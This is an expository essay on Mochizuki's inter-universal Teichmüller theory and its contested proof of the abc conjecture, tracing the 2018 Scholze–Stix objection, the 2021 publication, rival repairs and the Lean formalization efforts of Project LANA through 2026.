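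The points of an elliptic curve can be added together, so for any prime *l* we can look for points that give zero when *l* copies are added. At each bad prime, *l* of these points correspond to the solutions of *x<sup>l</sup>* = 1. If the same *l* points correspond to these solutions at every bad prime, Mochizuki calls them a global multiplicative subspace. Treating those points as zero produces a new elliptic curve with *q<sup>l</sup>* in place of *q*, so its height is *lh*. But work by Gerd Faltings limits how much the height can change between the two curves, so *lh* is at most *h* plus a small error, and *h* is therefore bounded.

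Almost no elliptic curve has a global multiplicative subspace, as Project LANA explains, so Mochizuki tries to simulate one. He moves to a larger number field, in which each original prime splits into several. For each original prime, he selects one of these where the right points are in place. He cannot keep only the selected primes in an ordinary ring, so he has to dismantle the ring.

### From the model to the theory

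The main terms of IUT correspond roughly to parts of the power-map model.

| In the model | In IUT |
|---|---|
| One copy of the ring | A Hodge theater |
| What both copies share | A prime-strip |
| Gluing *x<sup>N</sup>* to *x* | The theta-link |
| No counterpart | The log-link |
| One description that fits both copies | The multiradial representation |
| The error | Three indeterminacies |

A **Hodge theater** contains the arithmetic of one elliptic curve over a number field, arranged so that addition and multiplication can be separated. It includes the local Galois groups, the fundamental groups of related curves, and the multiplicative systems that these groups act on.

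A **prime-strip** contains less information. For each selected prime *p*, it keeps the local Galois group and its action on the units, which are roughly the numbers that *p* does not divide. It also keeps a line with a marked point, called the pilot, which records the size of *q* or of one of its powers. Since the line has no fixed scale, a pilot for *q* cannot be told apart from a pilot for a power of *q*. The Galois group cannot be used to tell them apart either, because all its symmetries leave *q* and its powers unchanged.

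The **theta-link** joins two Hodge theaters by identifying their prime-strips. It uses the powers *q*, *q*<sup>4</sup>, *q*<sup>9</sup> and so on, with exponents *j*² for *j* from 1 to (*l* − 1)/2, instead of a single power *q<sup>N</sup>*. (Here *q* stands for a fixed root of the original *q*.) These powers are special values of a theta function, a type of infinite series, and together they form the theta-pilot. The theta-link identifies the theta-pilot in the first theater with the pilot for *q*, or *q*-pilot, in the second. The average exponent, *l*(*l* + 1)/12, takes the place of *N*. For *l* = 11, the exponents are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and their average is 11.

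The **log-link** joins Hodge theaters by the *p*-adic logarithm. The theta-link preserves the units as a multiplicative system. Logarithms turn products into sums, so they can convert this system into an additive one, in which regions have volumes. The argument uses two infinite columns of Hodge theaters, with log-links running up each column and a theta-link across the middle, so the diagram looks like a letter H. Each column has regions called log-shells, which contain the logarithms of the units and the ordinary integers at the prime in question. A log-shell can be reconstructed from the Galois group alone, so it is available on both sides of the theta-link.

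The **multiradial representation** describes the theta-pilot inside a container built from log-shells. Fesenko explains the name with Mochizuki's image of a wheel in which each spoke is a different ring structure. A construction is multiradial if its output from one spoke also makes sense from the others.

This introduces three indeterminacies. First, once we forget where the Galois groups came from, we have to allow every possible way of matching them across the link. Second, the same applies to the units. Third, because taking logarithms does not commute with the reconstruction, we know only that certain results remain inside the log-shell, not exactly where they are.

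### Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12

Both statements are in the third paper. Theorem 3.11 is the claim that the multiradial representation exists. On Project LANA's account, the theorem gives an algorithm that takes a prime-strip and produces a collection of regions in the container, which are the possible positions of the theta-pilot given the three indeterminacies. Mochizuki claims that the algorithm is valid in the ring structures on both sides of the theta-link at once, although the link does not match addition on one side with addition on the other.

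Corollary 3.12 is an inequality between two volumes, measured on a logarithmic scale:

−|log(*q*)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|.

The left side is the volume of the *q*-pilot, calculated in the usual way in the second Hodge theater. The right side is the volume of the holomorphic hull, the smallest region of a suitable shape that contains all the possible positions of the theta-pilot.

Mochizuki derives the corollary from the theorem by arguing that there are two equivalent ways to calculate the volume of the *q*-pilot. One is the usual way, and the other uses the theta-link, which treats the *q*-pilot and the theta-pilot as the same prime-strip. Mochizuki runs the algorithm on that prime-strip and reads the output in the ring structure of the second theater. He concludes that the volume of the *q*-pilot must be among the possible volumes the algorithm allows, so it cannot exceed the volume of the hull. Critics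 think the gap is in this step. Mochizuki considers this step not so difficult and thinks the proof of Theorem 3.11 is the part that deserves attention.

Multiplying a region by *p* lowers its logarithmic volume by log *p*, so the *q*-pilot has volume −*h*. Without the indeterminacies, the theta-pilot would have volume −*Nh*, where *N* is the average exponent. The indeterminacies and the hull make the region larger, so its volume is at most −*Nh* + *C* for some error *C*. Corollary 3.12 would then bound the height by giving −*h* ≤ −*Nh* + *C*, which is a rearrangement of the inequality from the model.

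The fourth paper estimates the error. To yield Szpiro's conjecture, *C*/(*N* − 1) must be about six times the logarithm of the conductor. The error may therefore grow with the number and size of the bad primes, but it can depend only slightly on the powers to which they divide the discriminant, because the conjecture is supposed to limit those powers.

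## Eight years of workshops, objection and publication, 2012–2021

Number theorists had good reason to take Mochizuki's papers seriously in August 2012, since he had already proved a famous conjecture of Grothendieck's, but the papers were hard to read. By November the mathematician Cathy O'Neil was arguing on her blog that the abc conjecture remained unproved, even if everything Mochizuki had written was correct.

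### Who owes whom an explanation

O'Neil held that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. She compared Mochizuki with Wiles and Grigori Perelman. Wiles lectured on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and, after he and Taylor had repaired it, explained the new version. Perelman wrote little more than an outline of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, but he used a method of Richard Hamilton's that experts already knew, and he answered their questions. O'Neil thought that anyone else who eventually read all of Mochizuki's work and rewrote it in normal language would deserve equal credit, and she proposed the name "Mochizuki and M Theorem".

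Her definition of proof is too strict. If someone found a correct proof in a dead mathematician's desk, it would be odd to say that it became a proof only when people read it. Her point about who should do the work is harder to dismiss. Only Mochizuki knew which of his thousands of pages mattered most, and an outsider might need a year to find out.

Mochizuki turned down invitations to lecture abroad. He also refused interviews, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). He did explain the theory to people who came to Kyoto, such as Fesenko, who visited in December 2014. In *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15–20, 2018* (2019), he wrote that a week of discussion had never been enough for anyone and that real progress usually took months. That may well be true of a theory this unfamiliar, but it meant number theorists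 had to put other work aside for months before knowing whether the theory was worth the effort.

### Oxford and Kyoto

Fesenko, Minhyong Kim and Kobi Kremnitzer tried to shorten the process with a workshop in Oxford on 7–11 December 2015. Mochizuki stayed in Japan and answered questions by video. *Oxford Workshop on IUT Theory of Shinichi Mochizuki* (2021) collects the talks. The workshop mostly failed to clarify the proof, as the news report *Meeting of math minds fails to clear up ABC conjecture proof* (2015) said the following week.

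One participant was Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford. Conrad (2015), in *Notes on the Oxford IUT workshop*, called Mochizuki a brilliant mathematician, so he had not come to dismiss the work. Dupuy and Hilado (2020), in *The Statement of Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12, Initial Theta Data*, recall that during one session Conrad asked whether the central inequality was between two real numbers. The papers had been public for more than three years, and an expert who still had to ask this about the main claim was in no position to check its proof.

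A second workshop followed in Kyoto in July 2016, and this time Mochizuki took part in person. His institute, RIMS, published a selection of participants' comments in *Feedback on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016* (2016). Jamshid Derakhshan called the proof and its concepts deep, powerful and beautiful, and said he was reading the papers with pleasure. Vesselin Dimitrov described the conference as enriching and enjoyable. These comments suggest that the theory had won some enthusiasts, but they don't show whether any particular step works.

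A small group did say it had checked the whole theory. Mochizuki wrote that his colleagues had read it, reread it and presented it in seminars countless times since 2012, finding only misprints and minor inaccuracies, and he cited Fesenko's estimate of at least 30 verifications. People who learn an argument from the same teacher can share the same mistake, so that number is less reassuring than it sounds. The second program for the four-colour theorem was persuasive because Fijavž had written it separately. A comparable check of IUT would have been a proof of Corollary 3.12 written by someone outside the group, in terms other number theorists could follow.

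### Five days in March 2018

Scholze had doubted the theory for some time. In May 2015 he had emailed Mochizuki a question about the order in which the log-links and theta-links are applied, and he found the answers unsatisfactory. In March 2018 he travelled to Kyoto with Jakob Stix, a specialist in anabelian geometry at Frankfurt. They met Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi for five days, and all four kept the meeting secret until it was over. Mochizuki did most of the explaining, at a whiteboard, while Scholze and Stix challenged him.

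Neither side persuaded the other. That summer Scholze and Stix published *Why abc is still a conjecture*, a ten-page report in which they concluded that there was no proof and that small modifications would not rescue the strategy. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory and had found no flaw in it.

By Mochizuki's account, his visitors did not dispute that the algorithms of Theorem 3.11 were valid. They thought the theorem had no real content, and they wrote in their report that it becomes trivial, rather than false, under their simplifications. The dispute was therefore about how anyone could derive an inequality as strong as Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.

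Scholze and Stix made drastic simplifications. A Hodge theater contains a great deal of data, but by Mochizuki's own theorems, choosing one amounts to choosing a curve isomorphic to the original elliptic curve with a point removed. They therefore replaced each theater with that curve. Since the fundamental group of such a curve determines the curve, they could not see why the proof needed groups rather than curves. They also matched identical copies of an object by pairing each element with the same element in the other copy.

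Scholze and Stix defended their simplifications by saying that Mochizuki had accepted some of them and had been unable to explain, during the week, why the others were not allowed. They were certain the problem would remain if all the details were put back. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), Mochizuki disputed this account of the meeting. He denied agreeing that they understood the deeper parts of the theory. In his view, they had picked up many technical details without seeing what the constructions were for.

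### Where the factor N goes

The objection starts by distinguishing actual numbers from marked points. The theta-pilot begins as actual powers of *q*, whose average size on a logarithmic scale is *N* times that of *q*. But the theta-link matches only the marked points in the prime-strips, which lie on lines with no scale. Comparing volumes then requires putting scales back on the lines.

Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of the lines. The two lines from the prime-strips are at the top, joined by the theta-link. The lines below them are for the actual powers of *q* on one side and *q* itself on the other. Two copies of the ordinary real numbers, one for each theater, are at the bottom, and they must agree for an inequality between them to mean anything. The connections form a loop, and the argument depends on whether a number carried round it comes back unchanged.

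A small version with one factor, *N* = 11 and a curve of height 20 shows the difficulty. The theta-pilot is at −220 on the first theater's scale, and the *q*-pilot is at −20 on the second theater's scale. Under the theta-link, these are the same point. We can then do one of the following.

- **Convert between the scales as the link requires**, dividing by 11. The theta-pilot moves to −20, and Corollary 3.12 becomes −20 ≤ −20 + *C*, where *C* is the error. This holds for a curve of any height as long as *C* is not negative, so it gives no bound.
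- **Treat the two scales as the same**, since both theaters come from the same curve. The theta-pilot stays at −220, and we get the useful inequality −20 ≤ −220 + *C*. But the link has already matched −220 with −20, so a number carried round the loop comes back 11 times as large or 11 times as small. If the loop must be consistent, this is a contradiction.
- **Let the scales agree only approximately.** The error then has to cover the distance from −220 to −20, so *C* is at least 200. With *C* = 200 the inequality again says −20 ≤ −20. For any height *h*, the error must be at least (*N* − 1)*h*, and the bound *h* ≤ *C*/(*N* − 1) no longer limits *h*.

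The same thing happens in the formulas from the report. Write *H* for the sum of the sizes of the original *q*'s and *D* for a measure of how complicated the curve's number field is. For *l* = 11, leaving out smaller terms, Mochizuki's inequality is

−*H*/22 ≤ 3*D* − *H*/2,

which gives *H* ≤ 6.6*D*, close to what Szpiro's conjecture requires. If we leave out the exponents *j*², as Scholze and Stix think a consistent calculation must, the last term becomes *H*/22. It then cancels with the left side, leaving 0 ≤ 3*D*, which is true of every curve.

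Scholze and Stix raised this at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki answered that the diagram does commute, meaning that both routes through it give the same result, once one allows for the blurring caused by the indeterminacies. Scholze and Stix concluded that the blurring would have to be by a factor of order *l*², which is about the size of *N*, and that so much blurring would make the inequality useless.

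### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki gave a toy version of his own, with *N* = 2. Let *A* and *B* be positive numbers that satisfy −2*B* = −*A*, which stands for the theta-link. Suppose one then proves −2*B* ≤ −2*A* + 1, which stands for Theorem 3.11. Replacing −2*B* with −*A* gives −*A* ≤ −2*A* + 1, so *A* is at most 1. In his view, Scholze and Stix had in effect added the assumption that *A* = *B*. Adding it causes a contradiction, because *A* = *B* and −2*B* = −*A* together make both numbers zero rather than positive.

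He compared this with two ways of multiplying points of the plane by *i*, the square root of −1. The usual rule takes the point (1, 0) to (0, 1). Another rule takes (1, 0) to (0, ½) and (0, 1) to (−2, 0). Each rule makes the plane into a copy of the complex numbers, but a square under the usual rule is twice as tall as it is wide under the other. If we convert both planes to the standard complex numbers and match them there, we lose the stretching, which is the quantity we wanted to measure. Mochizuki thought his visitors had made the same mistake with IUT.

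The reply also explains why Mochizuki wants the indeterminacies. The theta-link carries the units along with the powers of *q*. If we match every unit with itself, this determines a matching of the two number systems that takes *q*<sup>4</sup> to *q*<sup>4</sup>, but under the link *q*<sup>4</sup> must correspond to *q*. We could avoid the clash by treating the units and the powers as unrelated, but Mochizuki's algorithms work only if both come from the same ring. He therefore allows every suitable matching of the units at once, which gives rise to the first two indeterminacies.

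Mochizuki's most direct answer is that the loop in the diagram never occurs in his proof. He says that Theorem 3.11 places objects from both sides of the link in one common container, which introduces the indeterminacies, and that the container has a single way to measure volume, so there are no scales to reconcile. He also complained that the draft he saw in May did not mention log-shells, the multiradial representation or the indeterminacies. The July version mentions all three, but only in passing.

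### What a defender would have to exhibit

Logically, Mochizuki is right that if a contradiction appears only after somebody adds an assumption, the fault may lie with the assumption. Taylor Dupuy, a number theorist at the University of Vermont, made a similar point in April 2020 in the comments on *Latest on abc*, a post on Peter Woit's blog. He wrote that the report proves that if we may identify the Hodge theaters and also give both pilots their actual sizes, then *l*(*l* + 1)/12 = 1. The only prime that satisfies this equation is 3, and IUT requires *l* to be at least 5. Since Mochizuki rejects the identification, Dupuy concluded that nobody had proved Mochizuki's method could not work.

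But an author has to prove a result even if no one has refuted it. In Mochizuki's toy version, *A* = 10 and *B* = 5 satisfy the equation −2*B* = −*A* but violate the inequality −2*B* ≤ −2*A* + 1, because −10 is greater than −19. The equation alone allows *A* to be arbitrarily large, so the bound on *A* has to come from the inequality, which the example assumes someone has proved.

In the version with *N* = 11, a defender would have to describe the container and its measure of volume, then show that the *q*-pilot at −20 fits inside a region of volume −220 + *C*. The reason must apply to every curve without assuming anything about its height, and *C* must not grow in proportion to that height. Mochizuki's reason is that the link makes the two pilots the same prime-strip. Scholze answers in the same comments that a prime-strip does not record whether its marked point came from *q* or from powers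 of *q*. The calculation must use the powers to arrive at −220, but must also discard them to treat the two pilots as one. A defender would therefore have to show exactly how the algorithm recovers the powers from the prime-strip, and why its answer still applies to *q*.

Dupuy suggested that one could cut the loop where the theta-pilot is related to the actual powers. Scholze replied that this would effectively remove the powers from the proof, and that Mochizuki does use that relation in his text.

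The indeterminacies need a similar demonstration. Scholze asked what they accomplish, since changing how we match two Galois groups only replaces a ring with an isomorphic one. He knew of no diagram that fails to commute with the obvious matching but commutes after such a change. He also argued that every step would still work with a single fundamental group, and that the method would then prove a form of abc too strong to be true. Dupuy had reservations about that claim and pointed out that Mochizuki does not use a single group. An explicit diagram of the kind Scholze described would have been a much better answer than another explanation of why the copies are distinct.

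Mochizuki argued that it was his critics who lacked a justification. In a later response to them, which Woit quotes in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, he wrote that the only reason he could find for their identification was "I don't see why not". He is partly right, since Scholze and Stix do say that he failed to convince them that the identification was wrong. But because Mochizuki is the one claiming a theorem, a reader who doubts a step doesn't have to prove that every possible way of completing it fails.

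### Copies and labels

Much of the public argument concerned Mochizuki's practice of labelling copies of the same object to keep them distinct. He also speaks of an object's history, meaning the operations that produced it, and of deliberately forgetting that history. For example, if we forget the order of the set {0, 1}, we can swap its two elements. Theorem 3.11 depends on symmetries gained in this way, which let the two sides of the theta-link change places.

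Scholze thought that this confused a group with a group up to isomorphism. For example, the remainders 0, 1 and 2 form a group under addition, where 2 + 2 = 1. Two copies of this group can be matched in two ways so that sums agree, because 1 can go to either 1 or 2. If we know only that the copies are isomorphic, we have no reason to prefer either matching, but if we have the actual groups, we can choose to match 1 with 1, even after forgetting where the groups came from. Mochizuki's construction uses all the matchings together, and Scholze did not see what this gained.

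David Roberts, a category theorist, was also unconvinced by the labels. Category theory studies objects through the maps between them, and its users constantly have to decide when two copies of something count as the same. In the 2020 comments, Roberts accepted that Mochizuki's use of copies was consistent, though weird. He was more worried that Mochizuki treated isomorphic maps between whole categories as the same. He also thought Mochizuki could have used the eight years since 2012 to rewrite the papers in standard terms.

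Roberts was blunter in 2025, calling the labels "a complete non-starter" in the comments on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. He argued that two people who use the complex numbers do not need to put their names on their copies in case something goes wrong. He also mentioned an algebra textbook by Pierre Samuel. In the usual constructions, the whole number 2 and the real number 2 are different sets, so Samuel proves that one can replace the whole numbers inside the real numbers with the original ones. This is correct, but Roberts's point is that nobody needs to worry about it.

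The Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* makes a harsher comparison, likening the labels to a command that stops a computer from evaluating 2 + 2 = 5, so that the computer never returns "false". It was written by someone who came to agree with Scholze and Stix after studying the theory for several years.

That comparison assumes that the proof contains a false equation, which is the point in dispute. Two copies of the real line with two maps between them, one leaving every number unchanged and the other multiplying by 11, are consistent with or without labels. A contradiction arises only when an argument treats the two maps as equal. Labels can help readers remember that the maps are different, but somebody has to write down the maps to check whether the proof of Corollary 3.12 relies on their being the same.

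### An inequality between real numbers

Dupuy and Anton Hilado tried to make the disputed Corollary 3.12 usable by people who did not know the theory. Their 2020 paper states the corollary without proving it, and answers Conrad's question from Oxford by specifying that both sides of the inequality are real numbers.

Dupuy and Hilado write the region on the right side as an explicit set. They start with the region for the theta-pilot, apply the third indeterminacy, then the first, then the second, and take the hull. Mochizuki prefers to think of the first and second indeterminacies as acting together. Dupuy and Hilado also explain that the volumes in the papers are averages, not literally logarithms of volumes, which had confused readers. At every prime *p*, the container consists of many separate pieces. To compute the average, they take the logarithm of the volume in each piece, divide it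 by the piece's number of dimensions, and weight it by a probability.

Proving anything from the original papers had been difficult because each construction referred to so many others. Dupuy and Hilado got round this by treating Mochizuki's algorithms as black boxes, using a notion from mathematical logic to specify their inputs and outputs but not how they work. They had tabulated about 100 such constructions, which they estimated to be half of those in IUT. In the series, they planned to assume Corollary 3.12 openly and derive a version of Szpiro's inequality from it.

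This let readers study what follows from the corollary without first deciding whether they believed its proof. The paper also works out the required starting data for one well-known elliptic curve, and the same method could in principle produce a database of examples. Dupuy and Hilado did not know whether the computations would be practical on a large scale. One counterexample would refute the inequality, but examples alone could not prove it.

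Dupuy regarded Mochizuki's papers as a programme for proving abc, and the corollary as a conjecture. He thought the papers were not a proof in the traditional sense because they omitted details and had ambiguous definitions. He said this while defending Mochizuki against the claim that Scholze and Stix had refuted him.

### Acceptance in Kyoto

In April 2020, two of Mochizuki's colleagues, Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, announced at a press conference in Kyoto that *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* had accepted the four papers. RIMS publishes the journal, and Mochizuki is its editor-in-chief. He had withdrawn from handling his own papers, and a special committee under Kashiwara and Tamagawa had handled them. The four papers, ending with *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory IV* (2021), appeared in volume 57 in 2021.

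Such a recusal is the normal way to handle an editor's submission. It kept Mochizuki out of the decision but left the decision to people at the same institute, and it could do little to reassure readers who already doubted the proof. Dupuy noted the journal's high reputation and thought it quite possible that five excellent referees had understood the papers and found them correct. But outsiders did not know who the referees were or what they had said about Corollary 3.12.

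Specialists reacted as they had in 2018. Scholze told *Nature* that his judgment had not changed at all. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had spent years trying to verify the proof, said that the community's opinion had not changed much either. Woit wrote in *Latest on abc* that it was unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof of an important result while experts publicly maintained that the proof was flawed. When the papers came out, Scholze reviewed them for zbMATH, a database of reviews of mathematical literature, and wrote that the published version had not addressed the concerns he had raised in 2017 and 2018.

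Publication in a journal can usually settle whether mathematicians accept a proof, because few readers have an opinion about a paper before it appears. Most are willing to rely on the referees' judgment and expect any serious error to emerge later. With IUT, critics had alleged an error before publication. Anyone who had read both reports from 2018 wanted to know how the proof justifies one particular step, and a notice of acceptance did not include that explanation. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had at least stated which parts they could not certify.

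Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, suggests that the dispute may be what philosophers call a deep disagreement, one that resists rational resolution. It has some of the signs, since each side's best evidence counts for little with the other. Scholze and Stix regard their simplifications as a way to expose the essential step, while Mochizuki regards them as proof that the two have not understood the theory. Mochizuki reports that colleagues who knew IUT reacted with astonishment and sometimes laughter when he described the objections to them.

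But the dispute is narrower than most deep disagreements. Both sides accept ordinary logic, place the dispute at the same corollary, and agree that the conclusion fails if one identifies the rings on the two sides of the theta-link. In 2021 they lacked a proof of the corollary's inequality detailed enough for a hostile reader to check each map. The referees may have worked one out, but the journal did not publish their reports.

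## Rival repairs and the attempt to settle abc by computer, 2021–2026

Publication in 2021 did not settle the abc conjecture. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no proof or disproof that number theorists accept or that a computer has checked. Lenz, a fact-checking website, reached the same conclusion in August. To disprove the conjecture, somebody would have to show that infinitely many triples, not just one, have a quality above, say, 1.01.

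A computer has checked a weaker theorem, that abc is true "almost always", meaning that exceptions make up a vanishing share of all triples. There could still be infinitely many exceptions, just as there are infinitely many square numbers although they become ever rarer. *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture* (Srinivas, 2025) discusses a Lean version of this theorem from Morph Labs, whose AI system worked from a proof outline written by people. Srinivas wondered how often they had edited the outline before the system succeeded, but the number of edits doesn't affect whether the finished proof is valid.

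### Joshi's third position

Kirti Joshi, of the University of Arizona, disagrees with both sides of the 2018 dispute. In a "final report" of May 2025, he argued that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and that everything Scholze and Stix assert against it is mathematically false. He also claimed that his own theory fills the gap.

Joshi questions whether Mochizuki has shown that the number systems on the two sides of the theta-link are really different. The comparison is with classical Teichmüller theory, which studies surfaces. Gluing together the opposite sides of a square gives the surface of a doughnut, and a rectangle twice as long as it is wide gives another. Either surface can be stretched into the other, but not without changing some angles. The same surface can therefore have different geometric structures, and mathematicians can measure how much stretching it takes to get from one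 to the other.

IUT needs something similar for rings. Joshi (2024), in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III*, wrote that the proof of Corollary 3.12 needs several logically distinct "arithmetic holomorphic structures", and that Mochizuki had not proved that they exist. Labelling copies of one structure does not make them distinct, since two labelled copies of the square doughnut still have the same angles. On Joshi's account, Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that different structures were impossible. He says he has constructed them and used them to prove the corollary, after first proving a geometric version of it.

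Measurably different structures would answer part of the 2018 objection, because nobody could then treat the two sides of the link as the same. But they would not by themselves bound heights. Joshi would still have to show that one region contains what it must, with an error that does not grow with the height.

Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts Joshi's work. Mochizuki maintains that his own published proof is complete and needs no repair. Scholze wrote in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work", which would also rule out a repair that keeps the same strategy. These positions predate Joshi's construction and don't depend on its details, so they are weak evidence about whether it works. Woit wrote in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that the other experts he had asked were all pessimistic too. He hoped that Joshi would submit the proof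 to a reputable journal, and saw little point in discussing it until another expert was convinced and could explain it. Even fewer people currently vouch for Joshi's proof than for Mochizuki's.

### Boyd's interviews and Mochizuki's reply

In 2025 James Douglas Boyd published interviews with Mochizuki and other anabelian geometers at RIMS, along with his own analysis. Boyd had discussed the papers with Mochizuki at length and came to share Scholze and Stix's concerns about the basic set-up. He wrote in the comments on *Two Number Theory Items* that he had "grave doubts" about the abc proof.

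Boyd had asked why the theory needs separate universes. Mochizuki said they were needed to avoid "∈-loops", in which a set would end up as a member of itself. Boyd traced these loops to the prime-strips, which contain only selected primes but have to stand in for all of them. His derivation is shaky, because a set of some primes is a subset of the set of all primes, not a member of it. But Boyd thought the real problem was treating a part as equal to the whole, rather than the loops, and that the separate universes only postponed the contradiction. David Roberts replied that number theory works equally well in versions of set theory that allow such loops, so a theory that has to avoid them already has something wrong with it.

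One reader complained that Boyd had made a question of correctness look like a disagreement about philosophy. Woit was more favourable and thought Boyd had explained Mochizuki's thinking much better than Mochizuki had. The interviews suggest that the people closest to IUT care less about abc than outsiders do. According to Boyd, Mochizuki said on the record that he is not particularly interested in the conjecture. Boyd hoped that other mathematicians would find uses elsewhere for the algorithms that recover number systems from groups, since these have a separate history and do not depend on the theta-link. A research network run by the CNRS, the French national research organization, already works with the Kyoto group on related topics.

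Mochizuki denounced the analysis. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he contrasted journalism and story-telling with the practice of mathematics, and one of his headings refers to "ChatGPT-type 'hallucinations'". He then discussed what he considered mathematical misunderstandings, including the alleged contradictions in the set-up and the question of when two copies are the same. More surprisingly, in the last part he argued for formalizing IUT in Lean.

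The dispute has also attracted prize money. Lenz quotes a New Scientist report that mentions a prize of up to $1 million, and an anonymous mathematician complained on Woit's blog that substantial prizes had already gone to "nonsense work in the area". A prize can encourage people to study the theory, but somebody has to judge the entries, and mathematicians disagree about who is competent to do that. A formal proof of abc would mostly avoid this problem, since the judges would only have to run Lean and read the statement.

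### Project LANA

On 31 March 2026, Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University, an online university in Japan, revealed that a group had been working in secret towards formalizing IUT. It had begun preparing in the autumn of 2023 and started in earnest in September 2024. Kato said in ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the Lean check of Scholze's theorem, had given him the idea. Project LANA ("Lean for ANAbelian geometry") is building a Lean library of the main theorems of anabelian geometry and aims to put IUT into a form that Lean can check.

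Kato chose people with different skills and different histories with the theory:

- **Johan Commelin** and **Adam Topaz** led the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Topaz also does research in anabelian geometry. When people had asked Commelin whether Lean should be used on IUT, he had answered that it should only if Japanese experts in the theory took part.
- **Kiran Kedlaya** had attended the 2015 Oxford workshop. He had come to think that the inconsistency reported in 2018 was the result of a miscommunication, so he still regarded the proof's status as unresolved. He offered to spend "social capital" on persuading other arithmetic geometers if LANA reached a positive conclusion.
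- **Yuichiro Hoshi**, who was on Mochizuki's side of the table in 2018, had the job of explaining the theory to the others.

About seven students and other younger mathematicians also took part. They held bootcamps in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, and spent more than a year discussing the theory before they tried to formalize the disputed argument. Commelin reported that basic material on fundamental groups and related topics was already going into Mathlib, Lean's shared library. This material will be useful whether or not the abc proof is verified.

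By March they had reached a point in the theory that they could not get past. Topaz said they had come back to it repeatedly from different directions, and now understood it precisely enough to state it in Lean. Hoshi said many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. He regretted that he had not yet fully done his job.

### The step LANA could not follow

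The group published its interim report on 17 July. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members found two things unclear in how Mochizuki derives the corollary. The first is why his two calculations of the volume of the *q*-pilot are "tautologically equivalent", as he treats them. The second is how one of the algorithm's several possible outputs comes to be the same as the data determined by its input.

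The calculation using the algorithm gives a list of possible regions. If someone says that the square of their number is 9, we can list 3 and −3 and be sure that their number is on the list, because the list contains every number with that square. The algorithm's list contains possible positions of the theta-pilot, so somebody has to explain why the *q*-pilot is on it.

The theory is supposed to limit heights by showing that a curve's *q*-pilot must be one of the regions the algorithm lists. If the curve's height is large enough, its *q*-pilot is too big to be any of them, so no such curve can exist. But without a proof that the *q*-pilot must be on the list, the curve may exist and its *q*-pilot may be missing from the list. The whole bound depends on this step, so the proof must justify it explicitly.

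LANA has not decided whether this is a gap in the proof or a limit of its members' understanding, and it is still suspending judgment on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture. The group plans to keep talking to Mochizuki and to turn the remaining questions into statements that can be written in Lean. It does not appear to have announced a change of position between July and early December.

### Is this the gap from 2018?

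Woit (2026) wrote in *Various and Sundry* that LANA had ended up exactly where one could have predicted, with a precise gap at the point where Scholze and Stix had claimed there was a problem. He concluded that the journal had published a proof with a gap and that its refereeing had failed.

A commenter, Wolfgang Keller, replied with passages from the report that complicate this. LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their diagram of the two scales does not commute, and that a correction of order *l*² would make the inequality too weak to prove abc. But LANA does not think Mochizuki's argument needs that diagram. As the group understands it, he compares two quantities within the ring structure on one side of the theta-link, rather than volumes across it. The argument then depends on a compatibility condition that LANA describes as "not manifestly false" but cannot prove.

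Scholze and Stix had claimed that Mochizuki had not justified the step and that small changes could not rescue his strategy. LANA's findings support the first claim. On the second, the group thinks the diagram alone does not rule the strategy out. Woit answered that this changes nothing, because Mochizuki has never been able to give a convincing version of the alternative argument. That fairly describes the state of the proof, but it matters for future work whether mathematicians are looking for one missing lemma or trying to save a method that cannot succeed.

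The report also makes it harder to say that the critics have not studied the theory enough. Mochizuki could say that the five days his visitors spent on it in 2018 were far too short. LANA's members spent about a year and a half on it, taught by one of his colleagues, and at least one of them had publicly rejected the claim of inconsistency. If that is still not long enough, hardly anyone would ever count as a relevant expert. For now, the published proof is not transferable, even if it later turns out to be correct.

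### Mochizuki's five stages

Mochizuki has a separate plan for formalization, with Hoshi, Go Yamashita and others. In his April 2026 progress report, Mochizuki divided the work into five stages, starting with the disputed step and working backwards:

1. Derive Corollary 3.12, assuming Theorem 3.11.
2. Prove Theorem 3.11, assuming the first two IUT papers.
3. Prove the results of those two papers, assuming his earlier work.
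4. Formalize the earlier work, which dates from 1995 to 2015.
5. Formalize the numerical estimates, including those in the fourth paper.

He expected that his own group would have to write the basic code for the first two stages. Others could take on the later ones, perhaps with AI systems that translate written mathematics into Lean.

One Lean expert had advised Mochizuki to begin with the basic definitions. For IUT, these include the notion of an algorithm that turns one type of mathematical object into another in any model of set theory. Mochizuki first considered formalizing the language of set theory itself so that he could define such algorithms in general. After consulting other experts, he decided that Lean's ordinary commands would be enough for the first two stages.

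By April the group was still early in stage 1. It had written what Mochizuki called skeletal code for the last part of the step, from "Theorem 3.11.5" to Corollary 3.12. Theorem 3.11.5 is not in the IUT papers. Mochizuki created it by moving the construction of the hull out of the proof of the corollary, so that the remaining proof only compares the two pilots. The group was also working on code for the part between 3.11 and 3.11.5. Mochizuki had not released any code, and said it would need more detail before the public could use it.

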